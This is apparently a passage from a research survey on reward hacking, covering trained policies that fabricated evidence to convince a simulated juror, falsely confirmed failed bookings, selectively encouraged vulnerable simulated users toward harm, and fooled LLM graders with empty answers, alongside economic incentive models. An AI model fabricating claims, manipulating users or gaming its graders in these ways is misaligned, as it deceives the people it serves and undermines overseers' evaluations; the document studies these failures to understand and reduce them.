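Researchers can also measure how much of an effect on the judge carries over to people. Suppose adding a paragraph to an answer raises a judge's chance of approving it by 40 percentage points. If the paragraph raises approval among competent people by 30 points, three-quarters of the effect carries over. If it raises their approval by only 2 points, nearly all of the effect comes from a weakness of the judge.

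The test also applies to human judges. A trick that works on hurried raters but fails with competent people exploits those raters. So manipulation counts as exploitation here, although it is also persuasion in the broad sense.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a clear case of exploitation by accident while training a policy with a language-model grader that compared each answer with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", and the grader marked them correct.

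The team then gave a range of graders phrases like this, and single punctuation marks, as answers to five sets of questions. A person with the reference answer would reject all of these empty answers, but some open models accepted more than half of them on average, and leading commercial models of the time accepted between 6 and 15 percent.

Hiding the question from the grader sharply reduced the errors. On a set of school arithmetic problems, a grader with 72 billion parameters accepted about 88 percent of the empty answers when it could see the question and none when it could not. Comparing the response with the reference answer is enough to tell whether such an answer is right, so seeing the question was no good reason to accept it.

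In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added flattery, appeals to authority and similar devices to incorrect solutions to math problems. These raised language-model judges' scores by up to 8 percent on average, and prompts designed to counter the effect did not eliminate it. Someone who can check the math has no reason to give a wrong solution more credit for a compliment, so this is exploitation too. But a tired human rater might respond the same way, and a model trained on human writing may have learned the weakness from people.

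### Training a prosecutor to convince a simulated juror

A juror has no known solution to compare an argument with, as a grader of mathematics does, and has to decide how much to believe. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to argue for conviction in trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They took the cases from a dataset that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) compiled from court records of 1674 to 1913 in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*.

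In each trial, a model called the sender plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence. It has three rounds to convince a second model, the juror, which reports a probability of guilt after each round. A neutral juror starts at 0.5, while a stubborn one starts at 0.1 with instructions to discount weak or merely rhetorical arguments.

The senders were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in the juror's belief. The prompt told the sender to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty. With the stubborn juror, the test results were as follows:

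| Measure | Before training | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the juror's belief, smaller sender | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Rise in the juror's belief, larger sender | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per trial | About 1 | More than 6 |

This juror's belief in the defendant's guilt starts at 0.1, so a rise of 0.86 takes it to about 0.96. After training against the stubborn juror, the smaller sender fabricated evidence in nearly all of its trials, compared with 73 percent after training against the neutral one. The senders also fabricated more in two tasks they had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and advising a patient on nutrition.

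One trial concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After training, the smaller sender described a handwritten confession found in a back room and surveillance video from a pub, although the court records end in 1913, before such video existed.

Wei and colleagues labeled 8,800 simulated trials for 42 persuasion strategies and adjusted for the case, the prompt and the sender. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger rise in belief. Logical appeals and some other legitimate strategies were also associated with larger rises, so honest argument could help a sender too. These correlations don't show how much each tactic contributed, because one speech may combine several, such as inventing a confession and demanding a conviction.

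### What the juror could not see

The juror's prompt contained a summary of the case and the prosecutor's speeches, but not the list of evidence. It also stated that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor did reveal "is always true".

A competent person with the same information would also have believed the handwritten confession. By the test above, a fabrication like this persuades the juror by deceiving it, and the juror's response doesn't reveal a flaw in the network.

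A simple calculation shows how much the assurance matters. Suppose a genuine written confession turns up in 30 percent of trials of guilty people and 0.3 percent of trials of innocent people. A juror who starts at 0.1, trusts the prosecutor and hears of a confession should, by Bayes' rule, reach

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.003} \approx 0.92$$

If the juror knew that a prosecutor without a confession makes one up half the time, the juror would expect to hear of a confession in 65 percent of trials of guilty people and about 50 percent of trials of innocent people, so the same speech should raise the belief only to about 0.13. The experiment therefore shows that senders quickly learn to lie when trained against a judge that cannot check their claims and is told not to doubt them. It does not show how easily the same senders would mislead a juror who had the evidence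 or suspected fabrication.

The way Wei and colleagues counted fabrications supports this reading. They used the same Qwen model that played the juror, but gave it the evidence list in its prompt. When people reviewed its labels for 30 trials, they agreed with 95 percent of them. The model could therefore identify fabrications when it had the list, although being told to look for them probably also helped.

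Some of the senders' tactics look more like exploitation. A juror who knew when the trial took place should have rejected the surveillance video. A sender's claim that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%" adds no evidence. If that claim alone raises the juror's belief in guilt, it would probably sway a competent person less.

The fabrications also became easier to recognize as training went on. Wei and colleagues showed 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training to senders that could see the evidence, and the senders judged fewer of the claims from late in training to be true than of those from the start. The juror could not check the claims, so crude fabrications worked as well as subtle ones. If it had been able to check, training would probably have favored fabrications that were hard to detect.

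The senders themselves became worse at this task, with later versions accepting more of the same fabrications as true than earlier versions did. All versions made more mistakes when asked while playing the prosecutor. Some fabrications may therefore be errors the sender doesn't notice rather than deliberate lies.

Wei and colleagues trained the senders to detect fabrications. The senders became almost perfectly accurate at this but used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such strategy worked better. After 200 steps, the number of these strategies per trial had fallen by more than half, while the rise in the juror's belief had grown by only about a quarter. The model that could see the evidence determined the penalty, so the reward reflected information that the juror lacked.

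### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained policies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The ratings came from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in most settings and from GPT-4o-mini in one. The main policy was also a Llama model of that size. It had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations.

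Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of collecting ratings and retraining. In therapy-like conversations, the policy learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted approval for it. When a booking tool returned an error, the policy learned to say the booking had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the risks of harmful actions that users were considering and to agree with extreme political views. Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behavior.

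The false booking confirmation would also persuade a competent person, because the user could not see the error message. The encouragement in the therapy conversations would not persuade such a person, but it earned approval because Williams and colleagues had prompted the simulated users to reward it. In that case, the policy exploited a weakness that the researchers had written into the judge.

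They then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Even when just 2 percent were vulnerable, the policy learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement while treating the others properly.

An example with invented approval rates shows why so small a group is enough:

| Policy | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) | Average approval |
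|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 40% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Harmful with everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 90% | 70% | 70.4% |

Targeting raises average approval by one percentage point, which a developer might not notice. But it raises approval by 50 points in conversations with vulnerable users, and a policy that can recognize those users can learn from that difference. In the experiment, many descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible, though Williams and colleagues report that targeting did not depend on such an explicit cue.

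Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75 percent of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. But it improved the policy's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the policy safer than it was.

The team also used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had trouble detecting this kind of harm.

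### How closely simulated judges resemble people

Both experiments used simulated judges throughout, so their relevance to real products depends on how closely those judges match real people.

A simulated user may reward bad behavior more than real users would. Its prompt can give it the weakness under study, as happened in the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic, because users who took a harmful action always had a good experience and rated the conversation highly. A real user who receives a false booking confirmation may discover at the airport that they have no ticket, complain, and distrust the next confirmation. A simulated user can't do this because it exists only within the conversation. Any quirk in its network also recurs across thousands of conversations, so training can exploit it as it would an error in a reward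 model.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Real users may be lonely, tired or attached to a chatbot in ways that a short description doesn't capture. They also reveal more about themselves over months of use, which gives a policy more to target. Safety training may make a simulated user reluctant to approve of harmful replies that some real people would welcome. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority of people are as vulnerable as the simulated users. They avoided running the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

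People also differ in how they weigh evidence. Cheng and colleagues describe several mathematical models of this, including one by the economist David Grether. For two possibilities, guilt and innocence, it can be written in terms of odds:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta} \times (\text{starting odds})^{\alpha}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. When α and β are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. If a juror starts with a belief in guilt of 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) and hears evidence 20 times more likely under guilt, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.69. A juror who underreacts to evidence, with β = 0.5, reaches only 0.33. One who gives too little weight to the starting odds, with α = 0.5, reaches 0.87, so the same speech could lead the three jurors to very different verdicts.

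In Cheng and colleagues' tests, large language models given no instructions about how to update followed Bayes' rule fairly well, except that their verdicts changed when the same evidence came in a different order. The team also estimated α and β from historical verdicts in 446 court sessions covering 56,623 cases. For the stronger models, prompts containing these values matched the real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 percent better than prompts describing a judge's character. Fitting simulated judges to actual decisions therefore makes them more realistic, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues did this.

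### Images that mislead networks and people

Language models can be swayed by some of the same techniques that sway people. Researchers have also studied whether adversarial examples built to fool neural networks can affect human judgment.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that people can in principle have adversarial examples too, because an adversarial example need not be an input on which machines and people disagree. To find some, the team altered photographs to fool ten image networks at once, for example by making them classify cats as dogs. An error that the networks shared was more likely to carry over to people.

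People saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on pictures with the same alterations added upside down, which shows that the alterations did more than add visual noise. In another test, people had to choose between two animals when the picture showed neither. If the alteration made the networks classify an airplane as a dog, people picked "dog" more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally still recognized what the original photograph showed.

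Weak effects remain even without time pressure. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Sometimes the picture was of something unrelated, such as an omelet. One version was altered to make neural networks more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other was altered toward a different object. The results below include a brief-viewing experiment with the same design as Elsayed and colleagues' study. The size of an alteration is the largest change to any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

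| Judge and viewing time | Size of alteration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People, brief viewing | 32 | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with flipped alterations |
| People, unlimited time | 2 to 16 | Chose the version that networks favored 5 to 7 points more often than chance |
| People, unlimited time | 2 | Chose the version that networks favored 52% of the time |
| A network not used to make the pictures | 2 | Chose the version that other networks favored 85.3% of the time |

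Chance is 50 percent, so the smallest alteration shifted people's choices by 2 percentage points and the network's by about 35. The effect on people was roughly 6 percent as large as the effect on the network. People chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed from one object to the other, so they were not simply picking the clearer picture.

Other studies disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate the labels that networks give to strange images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that this agreement is weak and falls almost to chance when the images and answer options are chosen carefully. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid some of these problems by altering images much more subtly, but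 they find a correspondingly small effect. Their experiments tested only images, so they do not show how many of a reward model's errors would affect readers.

### A difference of degree

The argument that persuasion and exploitation differ in kind is that a text changes a judge's verdict either through its meaning or in some other way. A forged confession works because the juror understands what a confession means, whereas gibberish raises a score without conveying anything.

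Many cases don't fit this division. Flattery has a meaning, but it gives a grader no reason to accept a wrong proof. The altered photographs shift people's choices slightly, even though they give people no reason to see a cat in an omelet. The type of judge doesn't determine how to classify a case either, because a language model that follows an argument about evidence may also approve an answer that is only a colon.

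Persuasion and exploitation therefore differ in degree, measured by how much of a text's effect would carry over to competent people with the same information. That share is close to zero for gibberish and probably close to one for a forged confession shown to a juror told to trust it. The share also depends on what information the juror has. If the juror could see the evidence list, a competent person with the same information would find the confession much less convincing, and a juror that still believed it would be making its own error.

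The remedy depends on where a case falls on this scale. A juror deceived by a forged confession needs access to the evidence, but a grader that accepts "Thought process:" already has the reference answer and needs better training. Zhao and colleagues compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The original accepted 12.6 percent of empty answers on average, and a version other researchers had trained on 160,000 graded answers accepted 1.1 percent. When Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty opening sentences marked as wrong to that training data, the rate fell to 0.1 percent.

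## What economic theory predicts for each kind of judge

Economists have studied how employees, applicants and advisers behave when someone scores them. Several of their models also apply to training from human feedback, but how well the predictions hold depends on the judge. A fixed reward model applies the same rule to every response, no matter how much the policy has adapted to it. A human rater decides after reading the response, may suspect a trick, and may depart from any rule agreed in advance.

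### Paying for work that only raises the score

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the general model, an employer bases pay on a measure that captures only part of the job, and the employee shifts effort toward that part. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows in a related model that weaker incentives are better when the measure is imperfect, because strong ones misdirect effort.

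Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version that can be solved by hand. Let a₁ be useful effort, such as getting an answer right, and a₂ effort that only raises the score, such as padding:

$$V = a_1, \qquad \text{score} = a_1 + m\,a_2, \qquad \text{cost} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_1^2 + a_2^2\right)$$

The employer pays b for each point of the score. One more unit of useful effort earns b and costs a₁, so the employee stops at a₁ = b. By the same reasoning a₂ = mb. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is then

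$$S(b) = b - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m^2)\,b^2$$

It is largest at b = 1/(1 + m²), where it equals half of that weight.

| Points per unit of padding (m) | Best weight (b) | Useful effort | Padding | Surplus at best weight | Surplus at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/10 | −3/2 |

The easier it is to raise the score without doing anything useful, the less the employer should pay for a higher score. When m is 2, a full-strength bonus is much worse than no bonus.

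Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a stronger conclusion for tasks that compete for the same attention, a case Gibbons's cost formula leaves out. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the builder's attention away from care. If the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, a fixed wage is best.

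The model also implies that a measure is valuable if it leads people to do valuable things, which is different from being highly correlated with value. Gibbons credits this point to Baker. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, yet paying managers for earnings still encourages them to neglect the long term. Testing reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons has the same weakness. It shows how well scores track preferences among existing responses, not what a policy will do to raise its scores. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained were almost equally accurate but often selected different responses.

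This model's prediction applies to both reward models and human raters, because the model requires only a score that useless work can raise. Gibbons recounts that until 1992, Sears paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary ones. Customer approval was the measure, and the mechanics raised it through persuasion.

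Firms seem to consider risk, distortion and openness to manipulation when they choose performance measures. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, a 2004 study of incentive contracts for car dealership managers, compared measures on these three properties. For the most important bonus, firms appeared to use the best measure available.

### What limits a policy instead of effort

A policy doesn't get tired, but the KL penalty can do what fatigue does and limit how far training pushes each kind of behavior. Suppose responses vary in correctness and in padding, and each trait is normally distributed with variance 1 and a starting average of 0. Moving the averages to a₁ and a₂ gives a KL divergence of ½(a₁² + a₂²), which is the cost in Gibbons's model. With a penalty of strength β, the best-scoring policy has a₁ = 1/β and a₂ = m/β, so 1/β replaces the bonus weight b.

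The comparison fails for choosing the weight, because an employee's effort is a real loss and a policy's drift from its starting point isn't necessarily one. If drift and padding were both harmless, developers would do best to remove the penalty, because correctness would keep improving along with the padding. Distortion alone therefore doesn't explain why quality eventually falls.

Quality does fall if padding becomes harmful in large amounts. Suppose padding reduces the value of a response by ½a₂², and m is 2. True quality is then b − 2b², which peaks at b = 1/4 and returns to zero at b = 1/2. Since b is here proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, this curve has the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. Other mechanisms could produce the same shape, so the match is only suggestive.

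Difficulty of learning also works like a cost. If a given level of correctness is ten times as hard to reach as the same level of padding, the cost function becomes ½(10a₁² + a₂²), and training produces 10m units of padding for each unit of correctness. This fits a result from Tiwari and colleagues, who trained a small policy on competition problems it could rarely solve and found that it gained much of its reward from style. It also suggests that a more capable policy would exploit the same reward model less, but Gao and colleagues found about the same gap between proxy and gold scores in a larger policy as in a smaller one.

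### Predicting which qualities suffer

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to reward models. They replace the cost of effort with a fixed budget and divide quality into dimensions, some of which the evaluation ignores. For each dimension i they define a distortion index:

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

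Here w_i is the dimension's true importance and r_i is the weight the evaluation gives it, which is zero if the evaluation ignores it. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the developers' real aims, drives the policy's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that ignored dimensions never receive more effort than they should and usually receive less.

Suppose accuracy, user satisfaction and safety are equally important, λ is 0.5, and quality in each grows with the square root of effort. A reward model gives satisfaction a weight of 1.5, accuracy 0.6 and safety zero. The indexes are then 1.25 for satisfaction, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for safety. Effort is proportional to their squares, so satisfaction gets 64 percent of it, accuracy 26 percent and safety 10 percent, although each should get a third.

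Wang and Huang also state that a dimension with an index above 1 receives too much effort. That is wrong in general, because dimensions compete for the budget, so each index has to be compared with the others rather than with 1. If the reward model's weights were 3, 1.1 and 0, the middle dimension would have an index of 1.05 but receive only 21 percent of the effort.

Wang and Huang hope developers can calculate these weights before deployment, since automatic differentiation gives a reward model's slopes. But a reward model takes in words, not amounts of accuracy or safety, so developers would usually have to estimate the weights by changing one feature of a response at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for jargon and length. Wang and Huang allow for such experiments but have not run any.

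Their most distinctive prediction is that the same model will neglect more unmeasured qualities as its set of tools grows. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and each pair of tools that interact can go wrong together. If a fifth of pairs interact, 10 tools create 10 + 9 = 19 dimensions of quality, and 100 tools create 100 + 990 = 1,090. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool therefore covers 53 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 9 percent with 100.

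A single judgment of the final result might cover everything at once, since its coverage depends on which qualities affect the score, not on how many numbers the judge reports. Wang and Huang object that a single score covers only one dimension, but this doesn't follow. The score in Gibbons's model is also a single number, and it causes no distortion when m is zero.

### Selection without choice

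Economic theories of incentives describe people who compare their options and choose. They may not apply to a policy trained by gradient descent, which makes rewarded responses more probable, so the policy may pad its answers without deciding to.

The doubt is weak for multitask distortion, which only requires the policy to adapt to the score. If the policy starts at a₁ = a₂ = 0 and raises the penalized score by small gradient steps, the first step increases padding m times as much as correctness, because the score's slope in padding is m times its slope in correctness. The penalty shrinks both in the same proportion, so the ratio stays at m throughout.

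Wang and Huang reply to the objection by citing Milton Friedman's position that a model of behavior needs to predict well, even if nobody actually carries out the calculation. They would estimate λ by comparing a policy's behavior with and without evaluation. But this comparison could miss the problem, because a policy that has learned to flatter raters may flatter users the same way when nobody is grading it. The measured λ would then be zero even though the flawed score had produced the flattery.

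An employee can choose to stop padding as soon as they hear that it is no longer rewarded, whereas a policy will usually keep padding until developers retrain it, unless its prompt reveals how it will be graded. An employee can also think of a trick that nobody has tried, but reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy samples. Economic models should therefore predict best after long training, for behavior that the starting policy already shows sometimes. They predict poorly whether training will find a rare string of gibberish.

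### Supervisors who cannot ignore influence

A supervisor with discretion creates a different problem. According to Milgrom (1988, *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*), employees waste valuable time trying to sway managers' decisions that affect them. Milgrom and Roberts (1990, *Bargaining, influence costs, and organization*) call the resulting losses influence costs. These include the wasted time, bad decisions based on distorted information, and any losses caused by precautions against such influence.

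Milgrom and Roberts explain why managers can't credibly promise to ignore such efforts. Suppose a firm promises to promote the most productive worker so that people will work hard. Once the work is done, the firm would rather promote whoever looks best qualified for the new job. Workers foresee this and spend time polishing their credentials. Managers also depend on employees for information, and the employees who know most about a decision are often those it affects.

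Human raters depend on the policy in much the same way. A rater who doesn't know the answer has to learn about it partly from the response, and can't disregard every persuasive explanation, because many of them are correct. A fixed reward model applies its learned rule without exception, so Milgrom's remedy of limiting discretion is already in place. This protects it against pleading for special treatment, but the policy can still exploit any mistakes in the rule.

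Developers have discretion that the reward model lacks, because they decide when to retrain it, which behavior to penalize and which policy to release. If they make these decisions after reading a policy's account of its work, they are in the same position as Milgrom and Roberts's managers.

In an earlier essay, Milgrom and Roberts (1988) compare three remedies: restricting access to decision makers, changing the criteria for decisions, and paying employees to spend their effort better. They find that an efficient organization changes access and criteria first and uses pay only as a last resort. Restricting access resembles showing a rater the final answer without the policy's argument for it, which blocks helpful explanations as well as misleading ones. Paying for better effort resembles the penalty for dishonest tactics that Wei and colleagues subtracted from their prosecutors' reward.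 This ranking may not apply to training, where a developer can change a reward without paying anyone more.

### Supervisors who reward agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that employees may conform to a supervisor's opinions even if the supervisor wants honest advice. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss wants to know some quantity and pays an employee to investigate it. Because nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can reward careful work only by paying the employee for coming close to the boss's rough estimate.

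Consider a question with two possible answers. A policy finds the right one 90 percent of the time, and a rater's own opinion is right 70 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent and the rater approves of answers that match this opinion, an honest policy earns approval in

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$$

of cases. Deliberately wrong answers would earn only 34 percent, so rewarding agreement encourages accuracy as long as the policy can't tell what the rater thinks. If the prompt reveals the rater's opinion, a policy that always repeats it earns 100 percent approval, and its accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent.

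For the rater in this example, agreement is the best available evidence that an answer is right. The rater doesn't enjoy flattery and makes no error of logic, so a policy can become sycophantic even when its raters have none of the psychological weaknesses that people usually blame for sycophancy.

The theory applies most directly to users who rate answers to their own questions, since they often state their opinions. When other people rate the answers, the policy doesn't have access to each rater's view, but it can still learn what most raters believe and earn reward by agreeing with common misconceptions. A reward model can learn to reward agreement with the user, whose opinion is often in the prompt, even though the model has no private opinion about each case.

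Prendergast finds that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay altogether to keep their employees honest. Similarly, training could give subjective ratings less weight on questions where raters have opinions but can't check them. As with employees, weaker rewards would also reduce the pressure to find better answers.

### Judges who expect inflation

A judge who knows that people inflate their performance can correct for it. Bengt Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) is about managers whose ability employers have to infer from results. The managers work extra hard to look talented, which economists call signal jamming. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, but a manager who stopped would look less able than the rest.

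Suppose a judge sees an impression x, the sum of a response's quality, some inflation i and random noise. Quality averages zero and varies as much as the noise, so the judge's best estimate of quality is half of what remains after subtracting the inflation the judge expects:

$$\text{estimate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - i_{\text{expected}})$$

The sender gains one unit for each point of the judge's estimate and loses ½i² units for inflation of i. An extra unit of inflation raises the estimate by 0.5, so the sender chooses i = 0.5. A judge who expects this subtracts 0.5 and is right on average. The sender therefore loses 0.125 units without changing the judge's average estimate. The sender still inflates because stopping would avoid that loss but lower the estimate by 0.25.

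A reward model fitted to uninflated responses subtracts nothing, so it overrates the sender by 0.25. If inflation becomes ten times easier, the sender chooses i = 5. The judge who anticipates the change subtracts 5 and is still right on average, while the fixed reward model overrates the sender by 2.5.

*An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices* (Powell, 2012) presents a similar model of two managers who disagree about a decision. The manager without decision authority tries to sway the evidence, and the other corrects for this perfectly. The first manager tries harder to sway more reliable evidence, because the decision maker relies on it more. Powell sets aside the possibility that information becomes too complex to correct, which Milgrom and Roberts regard as an important source of bad decisions.

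Human raters can expect inflation, but to correct for it they need to know where it occurs and how large it is. Participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell which conversations contained more false claims. General distrust of AI doesn't help in RLHF, because deducting the same amount from both responses in a comparison doesn't change which one the rater chooses.

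Retraining gives a reward model a delayed version of the correction, but only for tricks that raters have noticed.

Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will put resources into making their work harder to evaluate instead of improving it. They suggest that this can happen without any strategy, because more complex work is harder to judge. The tangled programs that Wen and colleagues' policies learned to write could be a small example. If a judge can't tell how much a program's complexity hides, they can't reliably tell how much to lower its score.

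### How far evidence can move a rational judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow ask how much a sender can gain from a perfectly rational judge by choosing what evidence to produce. In their example, a prosecutor wants to convict as many defendants as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, the judge knows its design, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

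With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody. With a perfect one, the judge convicts the guilty 30 percent. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three innocent defendants in seven. The share of incriminated defendants is

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

The judge convicts everyone in a group of defendants because half of them are guilty. As a result, the judge convicts 60 percent of all defendants, despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

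The prosecutor can't win convictions against more than 60% of defendants, because a rational judge's beliefs, averaged over all the possible results, must equal the starting belief of 0.3. If the judge convicts a share c of defendants and needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict, then 0.5c can't exceed 0.3, so c can't exceed 0.6. Lying wouldn't get the prosecutor past this limit if the judge knew the prosecutor's habits, because the judge would discount the lies.

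A fixed scorer doesn't limit the prosecutor in this way, because its rule doesn't depend on how often the prosecutor produces incriminating reports. Suppose a network learned from past trials that such reports usually meant guilt, and convicts whenever it sees one. The prosecutor can then incriminate every defendant and win every case. A rational judge who knew the prosecutor was doing this would learn nothing from the reports, keep the prior belief of 0.3 that a defendant is guilty, and acquit everyone.

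A trained policy is more committed to a way of producing evidence than a human prosecutor is, because its weights are fixed between training rounds. But it may fabricate, and raters seldom know how it selects what to tell them. The simulated juror in Wei and colleagues' experiment initially put the probability of guilt at 0.1 and ended at about 0.96 on average. A rational juror who knew how the prosecutor argued would have ended at 0.1 on average.

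Under this theory, a rise in approval without a rise in correctness doesn't by itself show that human raters reason badly, since even the rational judge convicts twice as many people as are guilty. An error rate above one half is stronger evidence of bad reasoning, because raters would make fewer errors on average by tossing a coin. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of its answers about passages, so they evidently did not know how far to discount its arguments.

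Rational judges can also attract bad advice when they are free to reject it. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows more than the judge about several projects. The two agree about the projects' values, but the adviser ignores the value of choosing none. Suppose project A is worth 5, project B is worth 9 with probability 0.2 and 3 otherwise, and rejecting both is worth 6. B is worth less than A on average (4.2), but an honest adviser recommends it only when it is worth 9. A judge who trusts the adviser therefore accepts B when it is recommended and rejects A. Even when B is worth only 3, the adviser gains by recommending it because the judge would reject A, although both of them prefer A to B.

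A rater who can reject every cautious answer may create a similar incentive to recommend whatever sounds most promising. A rational rater would start to distrust such recommendations, which limits this pandering, but a fixed reward model would keep rewarding them.

### Choosing a rule before anyone responds

A fixed rule can be an advantage if its designer anticipates how people will respond to it. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues study a designer who publishes a classifier before people change their features to satisfy it. Suppose a lender considers anyone with a natural score of 5 or more creditworthy. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 1 per point, and a loan is worth 2 to them. If the lender sets the cutoff at 5, everyone with a natural score of at least 3 gets a loan. If the lender sets it at 7, only those with a natural score of at least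 5 do, as the lender wanted. Creditworthy applicants with natural scores below 7 still have to pay to raise them.

This approach fits a reward model better than a human rater, because the designer moves first and the rule then stays fixed. It requires knowing how much a manipulator gives up by manipulating, and the KL penalty helps because developers can calculate it for any response. The approach fails if manipulators give up almost nothing, because then nearly anyone can reach any cutoff.

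Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), find that a designer should commit to giving manipulable evidence less weight than would seem best after the evidence arrives. Suppose quality q and skill at gaming γ vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the judge gives the evidence weight w, a person games in proportion to both w and γ, so the evidence is q + wγ. The judge's estimate is w times the evidence, and the average squared error is

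$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

| Rule | Weight (w) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to honest data, then fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best response to the gaming that actually occurs | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Committed in advance to the best fixed weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The committed weight is lower because a lower weight also discourages gaming. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, a weight of 0.74 would predict their quality better, so a judge with discretion would be tempted to switch to it. If people expect the switch, they game more. A frozen network has no discretion, so it keeps whatever weight its developers give it.

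Ordinary training doesn't find this weight. A reward model fitted to honest responses uses a weight of 1. If developers retrain it with accurate labels each time the policy adapts, the weight goes to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles near 0.68. Each new reward model is accurate for the policy that came before it. To reach 0.59, developers would have to deliberately make the reward model less accurate on current data to allow for how the policy will react.

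*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the design of a reward model as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The aim is to choose the reward that produces the best policy once the policy has responded to it. The paper reports that such rewards consistently improve methods that steer a model's output without retraining it. The approach still requires preference data that reflect what people value.

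Frankel and Kartik's result also concerns one kind of evidence at a time. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, their policy became more confident and less accurate, so lowering the reward for one manipulable feature may raise the return from manipulating another.

### Predictions compared

The table shows how well each theory's premise about the judge fits a fixed reward model and a human rater.

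| Theory | Prediction | Premise about the judge | Fixed reward model | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
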